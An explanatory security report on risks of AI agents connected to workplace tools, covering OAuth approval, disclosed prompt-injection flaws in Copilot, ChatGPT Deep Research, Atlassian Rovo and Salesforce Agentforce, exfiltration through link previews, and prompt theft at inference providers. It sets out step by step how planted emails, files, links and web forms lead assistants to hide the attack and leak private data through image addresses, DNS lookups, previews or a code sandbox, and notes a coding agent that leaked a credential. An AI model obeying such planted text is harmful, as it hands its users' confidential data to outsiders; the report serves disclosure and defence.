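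Changing a policy is too slow to be the only response to a theft. Google warns that changes can take up to 24 hours to take effect, although most are faster. Wiz advises administrators to search for the affected app in Google Workspace and Entra, revoke its access directly, replace the credentials of everyone who used it, and then check those accounts for unusual activity.

### Whether strict approval backfires

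Employees who can't get an agent approved may connect it some other way. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) argues that personal agents will reach company systems with or without permission, and that companies should focus on making them safe to use. An agent can sign in through a browser with the employee's saved password, use an API key the employee created, or run on the employee's laptop and read whatever is there. OAuth consent settings do not control these routes.

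Some of these workarounds are riskier than the OAuth grant they replace. A service can't distinguish an agent that signs in with an employee's password from the employee. No scopes limit what the agent can do, it doesn't appear in the administrator's list of connected apps, and the company can't revoke its access without also revoking the employee's. A rule that led many employees to give agents their passwords instead of using OAuth could leave the company less safe.

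The article treats this outcome as inevitable, which goes further than the evidence. Hale's figure that half of workers use unapproved tools every month shows that the behaviour is common, but not that strict approval causes it. At Vercel, an employee appears to have connected an unapproved tool because nothing prevented it. A permissive policy did not lead that employee to a safer product. Many people who would click "Allow" on a consent page probably won't create an API key, so removing the consent option should prevent at least some connections.

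A reasonable compromise is to block high-risk scopes by default, leave low-risk ones open, and offer an approved agent for common tasks. Employees also need a way to request other apps. Google can let them request access to blocked apps once an administrator has restricted unconfigured ones. Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests* explains that the administrator sees how many people want each app and which data it has previously requested, and can have Google email employees the decision. Google drops an app from the list if nobody configures it within six months, but employees with deadlines are unlikely to wait that long.

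## EchoLeak and its successors: messages that instruct the assistant

Prompt injection, in which an agent follows hostile instructions in text it reads, does not require the stolen tokens that attackers needed in the Drift and Context.ai attacks. Sometimes the person using the agent types the instructions. The greater danger in the workplace is indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider puts them somewhere the agent will later read them for someone else, such as an email, a shared file or a web page.

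EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a well-documented flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the research team Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025. It exploited the way Copilot searches an employee's messages and passes the results to a model. Copilot is Microsoft's own assistant, but third-party agents also work this way.

### How an email became an instruction

Before Copilot answers a question, it searches the user's mail and files for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An email from a stranger can turn up in the search like any other.

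Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, assume an attacker who has no account at the company and can't use its Copilot. All the attacker can do is send email to an employee who sometimes asks Copilot for help. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker sends an email that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal material.
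3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out sensitive information, writes it into a web address on the attacker's server, and includes that address in its answer as the location of an image.
4. The program that displays the answer, such as Outlook or Teams, tries to load the image automatically. In doing so, it sends out the address with the data inside.
5. The attacker reads the data in the server's log of requests.

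Security researchers call an attack like this "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click on anything or even open the email. The attack works only if the employee asks Copilot something that brings the email into the search results. Aim Labs made this more likely by covering several subjects in the email that staff often ask about, such as onboarding and leave. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image, with no hint of where it came from.

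Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier trained to recognise prompt injection should have kept the email away from the model. A filter should have removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answer. The content security policy, which lists the sites from which the page may load images, should have stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server.

The classifier let the email through and the filter missed the link. The browser enforced the content security policy, but the policy's approved sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser therefore contacted Microsoft's server, which then contacted the attacker's server.

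Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection that caused actual data exfiltration in a production system. "Production" here means that researchers attacked a product in everyday use, not that a criminal stole a company's data. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) disputes how new the attack was, writing that the same kind had already appeared "in a dozen different products".

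Willison traces the problem to how language models process text. The user's question, the developer's rules and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence, and the model can't reliably take into account who wrote each part. A conventional program, by contrast, can keep commands and data in separate channels.

To try to restore the separation, Reddy and Gujral suggest that developers label outside text and tell the model never to follow instructions in it. This helps only as far as the model follows that rule. They also suggest keeping outside email out of any input that contains internal documents. This is a stronger barrier but makes the assistant less useful, since it could no longer check a customer's emailed complaint against the contract.

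### ShadowLeak and the traffic a customer can't see

In September 2025, the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, a similar attack on a third-party agent, ChatGPT's Deep Research, which writes reports from many sources. Users can connect it to a mailbox. Radware planted instructions in an email and had a user ask Deep Research to go through the mail. The agent read the email, took personal details from another message and opened a web address that contained them. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time Radware published.

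The difference from EchoLeak is which computer sent the data. In EchoLeak, the employee's own device sent it by requesting the image. The request went to a Microsoft address, so a security team could easily have overlooked it, but it passed through equipment that the company could monitor.

In ShadowLeak, the mail provider's servers delivered the messages to OpenAI's servers, which then contacted the attacker's server. The employee's browser carried only the conversation with ChatGPT. A company firewall or web filter inspects traffic that enters or leaves the company's network, and monitoring software on a laptop records activity on that laptop, so none of these tools can inspect the connection between OpenAI's servers and the attacker's.

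The customer might have found a record at the mail provider that an approved app had read some messages, but the employee had asked the app to do that. To check where an agent sends data, a customer needs either the vendor's records or a way to route the agent's requests through software the customer controls.

### The lethal trifecta

Five days after Aim Labs' disclosure, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

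- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry data out

In EchoLeak, Copilot had all three capabilities. It could read the employee's mail and files, it read the stranger's email, and its answers could trigger an image request. An agent that lacks any one of these capabilities can't be used for this kind of theft, even if its model readily follows planted instructions.

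The idea is useful because companies tend to approve connections one at a time. Suppose an agent can open web pages but reads only public product manuals, so there is little to steal. A year later, someone connects it to the personnel folder. The consent page for that connection lists permission to read files, but not the agent's existing ability to read strangers' text and contact any website.

The trifecta covers only data theft, but an agent that can't send anything outside may still follow a planted instruction to change a price or delete a record. A large share of the agents that companies want also need all three capabilities. A sales assistant, for example, would be of little use if it couldn't read customers' emails or reply to them. For many agents, the practical choice is therefore to narrow one of the capabilities rather than remove it.

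The third capability is the hardest to check. Most administrators would recognize sending email as a way to communicate, but they might not realize that displaying a picture can be one too. EchoLeak got data out this way, even though Copilot couldn't send email on its own at the time.

### An agent in a channel with guests

Suppose a manufacturer runs a chat channel for a product launch, with nine employees and two guests from an advertising agency. A third-party agent in the channel answers questions and can search the manufacturer's shared drive. An intruder takes over one guest's account and posts a long status update that contains instructions for the agent. On Monday, an employee asks the agent to summarise the past week.

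The status update is untrusted content, even though the agency is a trusted partner. The manufacturer doesn't control the agency's passwords or know who else can get into its accounts. A guest could also pass on a planted document without realising it.

How much private data is at risk depends on where the employee asks the question and what else the agent can reach. Slack's search limit for channels shared with another company wouldn't protect the shared drive, which the agent reaches through a separate connection. If the employee asks in a direct message instead, the search may still return the guest's post, and it can also include private channels if the employee has consented to that.

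Data can leave through the channel itself, because the guests can read anything the agent posts there. The planted text only has to make the agent include figures from the shared drive in its summary. Blocking the agent's web access would not prevent this. If the agent posts a link, the chat platform may also automatically contact the linked site to build a preview.

Cato Networks, a security company, demonstrated a very similar attack in June 2025 using Atlassian's MCP server, which connects AI agents to Atlassian's products. As Willison (2025) summarises the test, an outsider submits a support ticket that contains instructions. When an employee uses an AI tool to work on the ticket, the tool carries out those instructions with the employee's permissions. The outsider can then collect the data from the ticket. Shared channels carry the same risk, since outsiders can also write to them and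 read the responses.

The manufacturer has several ways to reduce the danger. It could make the agent ignore what guests write, but the agent's summaries would then leave out half the joint project. It could have an employee approve each post before the guests see it, which works if the employee reads the drafts carefully. The easiest measure is probably to install a separate copy of the agent for this channel, with a bot token and access to a single project folder, since an agent that serves a joint launch rarely needs the rest of the company's files.

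### The disclosures of 2026

Security researchers disclosed several more attacks of this kind in 2026. They differ mainly in how the attacker's text reached the agent and how the data left.

| Disclosure | Trigger | Data at risk | Exit | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (June) | Employee clicks a prepared link | Mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Image request, passed on by Bing | Fixed by the time of disclosure |
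| Rovo file flaw, Atlassian (August) | Employee uploads a planted file and makes a routine request | Jira tickets, Confluence pages, data from connected services | Rovo's tool for opening web addresses | None confirmed as of 8 August |
| RovoBlast, Atlassian (August) | Employee clicks a prepared link | Much the same | Image address that Rovo fetches | 8 July |
| SalesBleed, Salesforce Agentforce (September) | Agent processes a public web form that an outsider filled in | Customer accounts, contacts, deal sizes | Lookup of a domain name | 18 August |
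| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (December) | Copilot retrieves an unread email | Whatever the employee can reach | Image request through Bing | 15 November |
| | | | Link in a generated document | 11 November |
| | | | Code that Copilot runs | 17 September |

#### How the text got in

In SearchLeak, the attacker's instructions were inside a link. Copilot's enterprise search accepts a question as part of a web address, so a link can open the page with the search already filled in. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that Copilot treated this text as instructions. Clicking the link was enough to make Copilot search the employee's mailbox.

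The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so phishing filters were unlikely to flag it, as The Next Web notes. Checking the link's address before clicking would not have helped much either. In the demonstration, Copilot sent out the title of an email. Email titles often contain one-time security codes, and Taler warns that the attack could have helped someone take over other accounts.

Taler's company, Varonis, found a similar flaw in Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant for its task tracker Jira and its document system Confluence. A link could carry a complete prompt, which Rovo ran with the permissions of whoever clicked the link. According to The Hacker News (2026), the tester used this method to extract a private API key from Confluence and also tried it on data from SharePoint and Outlook. Rovo can also connect to Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers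 Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*), where it is a third-party agent.

The other Rovo flaw required an uploaded file. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, an employee uploads a document called "Backlog Guide", perhaps found online, and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo gathers tickets and Confluence pages, but also follows instructions hidden in the document and sends the material to the attacker's site. PromptArmor calls this a zero-click attack, though The Hacker News reasonably objects that the victim still has to give Rovo the file and ask for something. PromptArmor's stronger point is that Rovo sent the data without asking for approval.

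SalesBleed required even less of the victim. Companies that use Salesforce can put a form on their website that turns each enquiry into a sales record. Researchers at Zenity Labs entered instructions in such a form, and an agent built with Agentforce, Salesforce's AI product, followed them when it processed the record. Poireault (2026) stresses in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the attacker never had to log in to the company's Salesforce account. The form exists to collect text from strangers, so a company can't solve the problem by telling its staff to distrust unfamiliar messages.

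On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three zero-click attacks on Copilot that again used email. The team that found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, also found these. As with EchoLeak, an email stayed in the mailbox until an ordinary question led Copilot to retrieve it.

#### How the data got out

EchoLeak had used a Teams service as a relay. SearchLeak used Bing, which can fetch an image from another site to analyse it. The browser was allowed to contact Bing, and Bing's server then requested the attacker's address. Copilot had a safeguard that turned images in its answers into harmless text, but it took effect only once the answer was complete, and the browser had already loaded the image while the answer was still appearing.

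Data could leave Rovo more directly, through its tool for opening web pages. PromptArmor found that nothing stopped the tool from opening an address that Rovo had just composed from private data. The attack worked even when an administrator had turned off web search for the whole organisation, because that setting didn't remove the tool for opening pages. The Hacker News reports that Atlassian's page about the setting doesn't make clear whether it covers such requests. Before relying on a setting like this, a customer should ask the vendor which of the agent's tools can still contact an outside server when web search is off.

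The SalesBleed data left through the domain name system (DNS). Before a computer connects to a site, it looks up the site's name in DNS, and that query normally reaches a server chosen by the name's owner. An attacker who owns the name can therefore receive data written into it, even if no web page loads. Salesforce removes links to sites a customer hasn't approved, but Zenity's method got past this control.

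ReLeak could send data out in three ways. One used Bing again. In the second, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's servers contacted the link's address while processing the new file in the background. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. An employee who watched Copilot's answers closely would still have missed the leak.

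The third way to get data out was through Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Microsoft says in its documentation that no network traffic can enter or leave the sandbox. Cato's researchers broke through the isolation and sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft rated this flaw critical and raised its severity score from 7.4 to 8.6 out of 10.

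Several of these requests came from the provider's own servers, so, as with ShadowLeak, monitoring on the customer's network would not have detected them. Stopping them requires limits on what the agent's tools may contact, and for a hosted product only the provider can set most of those limits.

### Whether anyone has used these attacks

None of the published accounts describes a real theft by these methods. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak. Cato knew of no affected customers when it disclosed ReLeak. The Hacker News found no report of real attacks in either of the Rovo disclosures, and Taler and Poireault don't mention any for SearchLeak or SalesBleed.

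Some of these statements are stronger evidence than others. Microsoft runs Copilot's servers and could search its records for signs of EchoLeak. Cato can't see those records, so its statement about ReLeak mostly means that nobody has reported an attack. The Hacker News similarly points out that the lack of evidence of attacks on Rovo in two research reports doesn't show that none happened.

A victim might also not notice the theft. PromptArmor found that an employee who reopened the chat saw sensible suggestions for the Jira tickets and no trace of the theft. In SearchLeak, the response might have looked odd for a moment.

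Token theft had real victims in the Drift and Vercel breaches, while the evidence for indirect prompt injection in office suites consists of repeated demonstrations against working products. A company that can fix only one of these problems this month therefore has better reason to start with its unused and overly broad tokens. Limiting what each token can reach also reduces what a planted message could extract.

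### "But the vendors fixed them"

A vendor could reply, with some justification, that researchers found these flaws before criminals did and that the repairs worked. Microsoft, Atlassian and Salesforce run their assistants as online services, so they can protect every customer at once. If customers installed the software themselves, some would stay exposed for months. Most of the attacks also needed several weaknesses in sequence, so repairing any one of them stops the attack.

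But the reply doesn't hold for every case. PromptArmor told Atlassian about the file flaw on 23 May 2026, received a case number and sent two follow-up messages. It published on 5 August because it had heard nothing further and the attack still worked. Three days later, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix. Atlassian had repaired the link flaw in July, but neither research report indicates whether that change affected the file flaw.

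Copilot's history is a stronger reason for doubt. Little more than a year after Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, the same team again got instructions into Copilot through an unread email. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against prompt injection blocked none of the three new attacks. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made".

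Microsoft's fix for SearchLeak, in place by June 2026, evidently stopped that attack but did not block every way of making Copilot send data out through Bing. Between 29 July and 20 August, Cato reported its three attacks, one of which used Bing in a similar way but, unlike SearchLeak, did not need a click. Microsoft closed that route on 15 November.

This is consistent with vendors repairing the exits but not the underlying weakness. According to Cato, Copilot couldn't reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. As long as that is true, each new feature may add an exit. Two of ReLeak's three routes depended on Copilot's ability to create files and run code. Customers often want these features and vendors compete to add them, so the number of possible exits is likely to keep growing.

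New attacks may also be getting easier to find. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Copilot. The agents wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts. Criminals can use the same approach without reporting the weaknesses they find.

Vendor fixes are even less reassuring for a company that uses many third-party agents, because a repair to Copilot protects only Copilot. Someone has to look for the same weakness in every other agent the company has connected, and small vendors probably attract fewer researchers than Microsoft does. It isn't always clear which of a single vendor's products a flaw affects, either. For example, customers can give the code interpreter to agents they build with Microsoft's tools, but Cato has not confirmed whether ReLeak affected those agents.

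Customers can't repair the model, but they can limit what a successful attack can reach. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft introduced options to exclude external communications from Copilot's input in some situations. For Rovo, The Hacker News recommends tightening the underlying permissions and reviewing which apps and groups can use Rovo.

Administrators should test such limits after setting them. Atlassian turns Rovo on by default for apps on its Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, and an administrator can block it for a particular app. But if a site runs several apps from the Jira family, Rovo's search and chat stay available until an administrator blocks Rovo in all of them.

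## Link previews: data sent out by the chat platform

When someone posts a link in a chat, the chat platform often requests the page to build a preview card with its title, a description and perhaps a picture. If planted text has led an AI agent to write a link to an outside site with private data in the address, the platform's request sends the data to that site before anyone clicks.

### One link, from the agent to the attacker's log

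When Slack detects a link, it crawls the page and attaches a preview, according to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*. Slack calls this unfurling. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* notes that Slack does this by default for messages from both apps and people.

As in EchoLeak, the private data is sent as part of the web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites receive the whole requested address and commonly log it.

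Suppose a company is working on an unannounced product called Project Heron. In a Slack channel, an employee asks a third-party agent to summarise a supplier's document. The document contains planted text, and because of it the agent ends its summary with this link:

`https://notes.example/page?item=Project-Heron-12-May`

Nobody can register a site ending in `.example`, so this link leads nowhere. With a real site, the following would happen:

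1. The vendor's server posts the summary, including the link, to Slack.
2. Slack's server finds the link and requests the address.
3. The outside site logs the request, and with it the project's name and launch date.
4. Slack adds a preview to the summary if the site has returned anything to show.

The parties involved would have different records of this:

| Party | What it contacts | What its records could show |
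|---|---|---|
| Employee's device | Slack | Ordinary Slack traffic |
| Agent's vendor | Slack | The call that posted the summary |
| Slack | The outside site | The message and Slack's own request for the page |
| Outside site | Nobody | The full address, the time and the name of Slack's link fetcher |

Embrace The Red confirmed the last row with a harmless link to its own site. The site logged a request from "Slackbot-LinkExpanding 1.0", the name Slack's fetcher uses when it requests a page.

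The company's firewall would detect only a connection to Slack. The vendor's server also contacts only Slack, so a rule that limits which sites the agent may contact would not catch the leak unless it also covered links inside the message. But if the employee clicked the link, the request would come from the employee's browser and pass through any web filter the company uses.

Unlike ShadowLeak's victims, the customer has the message, and anyone who looks closely at the link can see the data in it. But people rarely read the end of a long web address, and by the time they do, Slack has already sent the data.

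### The 2024 Slack AI finding

An earlier attack on Slack's own assistant, Slack AI, required a user to click a link. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker with an account in a company's workspace could obtain an API key from a private channel they couldn't read.

The attacker creates a public channel, joins it alone and posts a message with instructions for Slack AI. Other members are unlikely to notice the channel, but Slack AI can search it. When an employee later asks Slack AI for the key, the search returns both the employee's private note and the attacker's message. Slack AI then follows the instructions and replies with a false error message and a link to log in again. The link contains the key, and Willison (2024) notes that clicking the link sends the key to the attacker's server.

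The employee would have had trouble tracing the answer to the attacker. In the demonstration, Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source, and the planted message didn't appear on the first page of search results.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August 2024. Five days later, Slack called the evidence insufficient. It said the information in PromptArmor's video came from a public channel, which all members can search, and that this was "intended behavior". The planted message was public, but the key was not, so Slack missed the main point. PromptArmor then published its findings.

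Slack patched the flaw, SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports. In Candid.Technology's *Slack AI vulnerable to prompt injection*, a spokesperson for Salesforce, Slack's owner, said the company had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data and that the attack required "very limited and specific circumstances". One of these was that the attacker already had an account in the workspace.

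That requirement may have ended on the day of PromptArmor's report, when Slack AI began to use uploaded files in its answers. After that, an outsider might only have needed an employee to upload a planted PDF. PromptArmor had finished testing before the change and did not try the attack with a file, but thought it very likely to work. It advised administrators to exclude files from Slack AI's answers until Slack had resolved the problem.

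Slack's newer search limits would keep the key out of a third-party agent's answer in a public channel. But in a direct message, an agent with permission to search private content can still retrieve a private note and a stranger's public message together.

The day after describing the attack, Willison (2024) pointed out that link previews could make it work without a click. If a planted message got a chatbot to post the attacker's link in Slack or Discord, the platform's request for the preview could leak the data. The risk was publicly known about eighteen months before anyone published results for a range of agents.

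### The February 2026 tests

In February 2026, PromptArmor set up a website to record preview requests and invited people to test their own agents with it. The site showed whether a chat platform had requested the address an agent posted, and what data the request carried. According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, users could then report which agent and app they had used, including combinations that produced no preview.

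The test has since ended. *The Agentic Browser Attack Surface You Are Not Thinking About* (Wondrasek, 2026) lists the main results as of late that month. Several involve OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through messaging apps. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building custom agents.

| Platform | Agent | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | Copilot Studio | Preview request, no click needed |
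| Slack | Cursor | Preview request, no click needed |
| Slack | Claude | Lower risk |
| Discord | OpenClaw | Preview request, no click needed |
| Telegram | OpenClaw | Preview request, no click needed |
| WhatsApp | OpenClaw | Lower risk |
| Signal | OpenClaw, run in a container | Reported safe |

For the last group, "safe" means only that the test found no automatic leak. Even without a preview, an employee who clicks the link sends the data, as in the 2024 attack.

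In the table, Cursor and Claude gave different results on Slack, so the agent's developer can evidently make a difference. OpenClaw gave different results on Telegram and WhatsApp, so the platform matters too. A buyer can therefore judge safety only for a particular agent on a particular platform.

Teams with Copilot Studio produced the largest share of the recorded requests, which Wondrasek attributes to how widely companies use it. People chose what to test and report, so the share reflects the number of tests as well as the behaviour of the product, and doesn't mean that it leaks more readily than the others. A few reports may also have come from unusual configurations.

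The tests also did not measure how often a planted message could make an agent write a harmful address, only whether the platform would fetch an address once the agent had posted it. An agent that resists most planted text would be safer than its place in the table suggests, but the earlier attacks on Copilot are a reason not to count on such resistance.

Wondrasek illustrates the risk in Teams with EchoLeak, but EchoLeak had to get an image request past a security policy. An attack through link previews does not have to do this, because the feature is designed to fetch posted addresses. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak is therefore little evidence that previews of links posted by other agents are safe.

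### When opening the message is enough

A web address can hold a password or a project name but not a long report, so an attacker can steal a link to the report instead.

In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated this with Copilot Cowork, an agent that Microsoft offers in Microsoft 365. The agent can create download links that anyone can use without logging in. In the demonstration, an employee uploads a "skill", a file that teaches the agent how to do a task, and asks for a review of the week's work. Five of the file's 81 lines are planted instructions that lead the agent to gather download links for the employee's files and send the employee a Teams message containing images from the attacker's site. The image addresses contain the download links.

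According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before posting in Teams, but PromptArmor found that it doesn't ask when the message goes to the employee using it. When the employee opens the message, Teams requests the images in it, and the attacker can then download the files. The attack worked in all five trials. Willison (2026) notes that emails to the employee's own inbox carried the same risk.

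This leak happens when the employee opens the message, whereas a preview can leak data as soon as the agent posts. It also uses images inside the message, so turning off link previews alone might not stop it. PromptArmor suggests that administrators block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which prevents the agent from creating the links. The block is a major inconvenience for employees, who can then view those files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in desktop Word or Excel.

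### Who should turn previews off

PromptArmor divides responsibility for ordinary link previews between chat platforms and developers. It wants platforms to give developers control over previews, and developers to use that control or pass it on to their customers. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* puts most of the responsibility on the platforms, but Slack already gives developers this control.

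According to Embrace The Red, a developer can stop Slack from automatically expanding links in an agent's posts by setting two fields, `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`, to false in each message. Only the agent's own posts lose their preview cards, and the agent can still write a page's title next to its link, so for most agents closing the leak is worth the loss.

The developer is also in the best position to judge the risk, because the developer knows whether a language model wrote a message and which private files the model had just read. Slack can tell that the message comes from an app, but may not have this other information.

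The argument for making the platform responsible is that previews are on by default, so every developer has to learn about the risk and remember to turn them off. A company with twenty agents depends on twenty developers to do this. Slack could protect all of them at once by turning previews off for apps. But many conventional apps post links to tasks or incidents, and their users would lose useful details because of a risk that comes from agents. Slack could instead turn previews off by default only for AI apps, which it already treats separately in its search rules. PromptArmor suggests that platforms let customers turn previews off in particular chats or channels.

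A platform can also show a preview without visiting the page. Roam's *Unfurling links* describes how an app on that workplace platform can register up to five domains and supply the preview cards for links to them. Roam doesn't need to fetch those pages, so an unknown site receives no request from it. But this works only for sites that an app has registered, which excludes most of the web.

Slack has a similar feature, but it creates a smaller privacy problem. Since a change announced in Slack's *App unfurls everywhere* (2020), apps that use Slack's granular bot permissions receive matching links from every type of conversation, including direct messages, even if they aren't members. The app's developer may therefore see private data contained in a link. This is much less dangerous than a request to an attacker's site, because the company must have installed the app, but the data still reaches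 another party.

Slack's preview settings give individual users limited control over whether Slack fetches a linked page. Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* explains how to hide previews or remove one from a message. By the time a user removes a preview, Slack has already fetched the page. Hiding previews changes what one person sees, so a company shouldn't assume that it stops Slack from requesting the page for everyone else. Slack also doesn't expand links in a message that contains more than five, but this limit offers little protection because an attacker needs only one link.

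PromptArmor found that OpenClaw's default configuration on Telegram leaked data, and that setting `linkPreview` to false in the configuration file stopped the leak. The person who runs the agent has to make this change. If an employee installed OpenClaw without approval, the administrator may not know there is a file to change.

Administrators of hosted agents usually can't change how the vendor posts messages unless the vendor offers a setting. Some vendors do, though not always as a security measure. Kapjian-Pitt's *Deactivating Link & Media Unfurling in Slack Messages* describes a switch for automated Slack messages and recommends it for a cleaner layout. An administrator who checks only a product's security settings could easily miss such a switch.

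An administrator can test whether previews are off by asking the agent to post a link to the company's own website with a made-up word at the end of the address. If the word appears in the website's log even though nobody clicked the link, something fetched the page automatically, and the fetcher's name often shows which platform it was. The test needs to cover each combination of agent and platform the company uses. It is worth repeating after updates, since a vendor can change how its agent posts messages without telling anyone.

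## Data residency: where a message goes

The company that runs an agent's language model may pass the messages it receives to other companies. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos tested where such text ends up by hiding decoy secrets in about two million prompts. It found three breaches, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*).

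### Two million prompts with decoys

Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services. Some went to the companies that build the models, and others to hosting companies, resellers and routers, which forward each request to one of many providers. Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else, such as a unique web address or a working AWS key for an empty account. If someone used one, Dragos could trace it to the prompt, model, router and privacy setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Many requests carried a "Zero Data Retention" flag, which is supposed to mean that the provider doesn't store the prompt.

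Attackers were copying requests at three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) dates the earliest break-in to mid-July. The largest theft included a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key once, to one provider, during a few short periods in late October, and the attackers took every request from those periods. Some of the keys were in requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers copied traffic as it entered the provider's systems, but KBY Technologies points out that nobody has confirmed the cause. If Dragos is right, a retention flag could not have protected those requests. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the flag.

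Other people read prompts without breaking in. On one marketplace, which gives each request to the cheapest seller, sellers offered models at low prices, turned on logging and collected what customers sent. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to servers with them. A routing service was also sending some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling its customers, but its operator has since told Dragos that it stopped.

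A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, sent requests to the web addresses in more than half of the prompts its models received. It did so for about two-thirds of the prompts marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention. The same thing happened when Dragos used US hosting companies that resell the lab's models, so choosing a US host did not keep the data from the lab.

On 24 November, the Chinese developer MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from forwarded requests, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them. The company found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). If MiniMax is the unnamed lab, this could explain many of the requests without anyone having read the prompts.

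One episode did involve people. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos concluded that whoever posted the link had a stored copy of the whole prompt, because Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters. But a log of web addresses would also have contained the full link, and the people who opened it may have been staff looking into Dragos's complaint.

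#### Whether direct providers did better

The break-ins were at hosting companies, and it was resellers who read prompts, which is a reason to prefer fewer intermediaries. *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) reports that Dragos recommends running a model on one's own hardware if affordable, and otherwise buying directly from the model's developer. But the Chinese lab was itself a developer, and one large US provider was still requesting a decoy address more than two months after a single request to its search service.

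The experiment doesn't show which group leaks more often, because Dragos did not test a random sample of providers and could detect only readers who used the decoy key. Someone who copied a prompt but ignored the key would leave no trace, so three is the minimum number of breaches.

Several companies have published their own accounts. OpenRouter, a large router, removed three providers and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer particular models), some of them only as a precaution. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) doesn't name the three, and they may not be the three that Dragos found. It links to notices from three companies, whose causes Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, summarises:

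- At Together AI, an AI coding agent published a credential that opened a private store of customers' prompts. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, adds that the company had collected these samples for routine software testing, and that they included five decoys planted by security researchers.
- At Phala, an attacker took over a server that lacked some of the usual protections and could read requests to one model for about 18 days.
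- At Novita, a routing error sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself.

Dragos tested model services, but a similar failure has affected workplace software. Notion, an online service for documents and notes, used Fireworks AI to run models for its AI assistant. Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep no data, but after attackers broke into Fireworks in October 2026, Notion learned that it had kept some (Cornelißen, 2026, *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*). The attackers reached chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that most of the transcripts could not be attributed to a particular customer.

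### One message from a European workspace

Data residency is a company's commitment to store or process specified data in a particular country or region. Its value depends on which data and activities the commitment covers.

Suppose a German manufacturer has chosen Frankfurt as its Slack region. An employee writes that a customer's purchasing manager, whom the message names, has missed a third payment, and asks a third-party agent to find similar cases. The message could then reach all of these places:

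| Place | What it may hold | What a promise of EU storage can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | The original message | Where Slack processes the message, and where it stores other kinds of data |
| Agent vendor's server | The message, the employee's details and the search results | The vendor's own hosting, which Slack's promise doesn't cover |
| Model provider | The prompt and the answer, at least while the model runs | Processing in another country, even if the provider stores nothing there |
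| Vendor's search index | Passages from messages, or numerical representations of their meaning | A separate indexing service in another region |
| Logs | Errors, checks for abuse and samples kept for testing | Full prompts in a monitoring system outside the EU |
| Backups | Older copies of any of the above | A second region, and copies that outlast the original |
| Support staff | Whatever an engineer opens to solve a problem | Access from another country to data stored in the EU |

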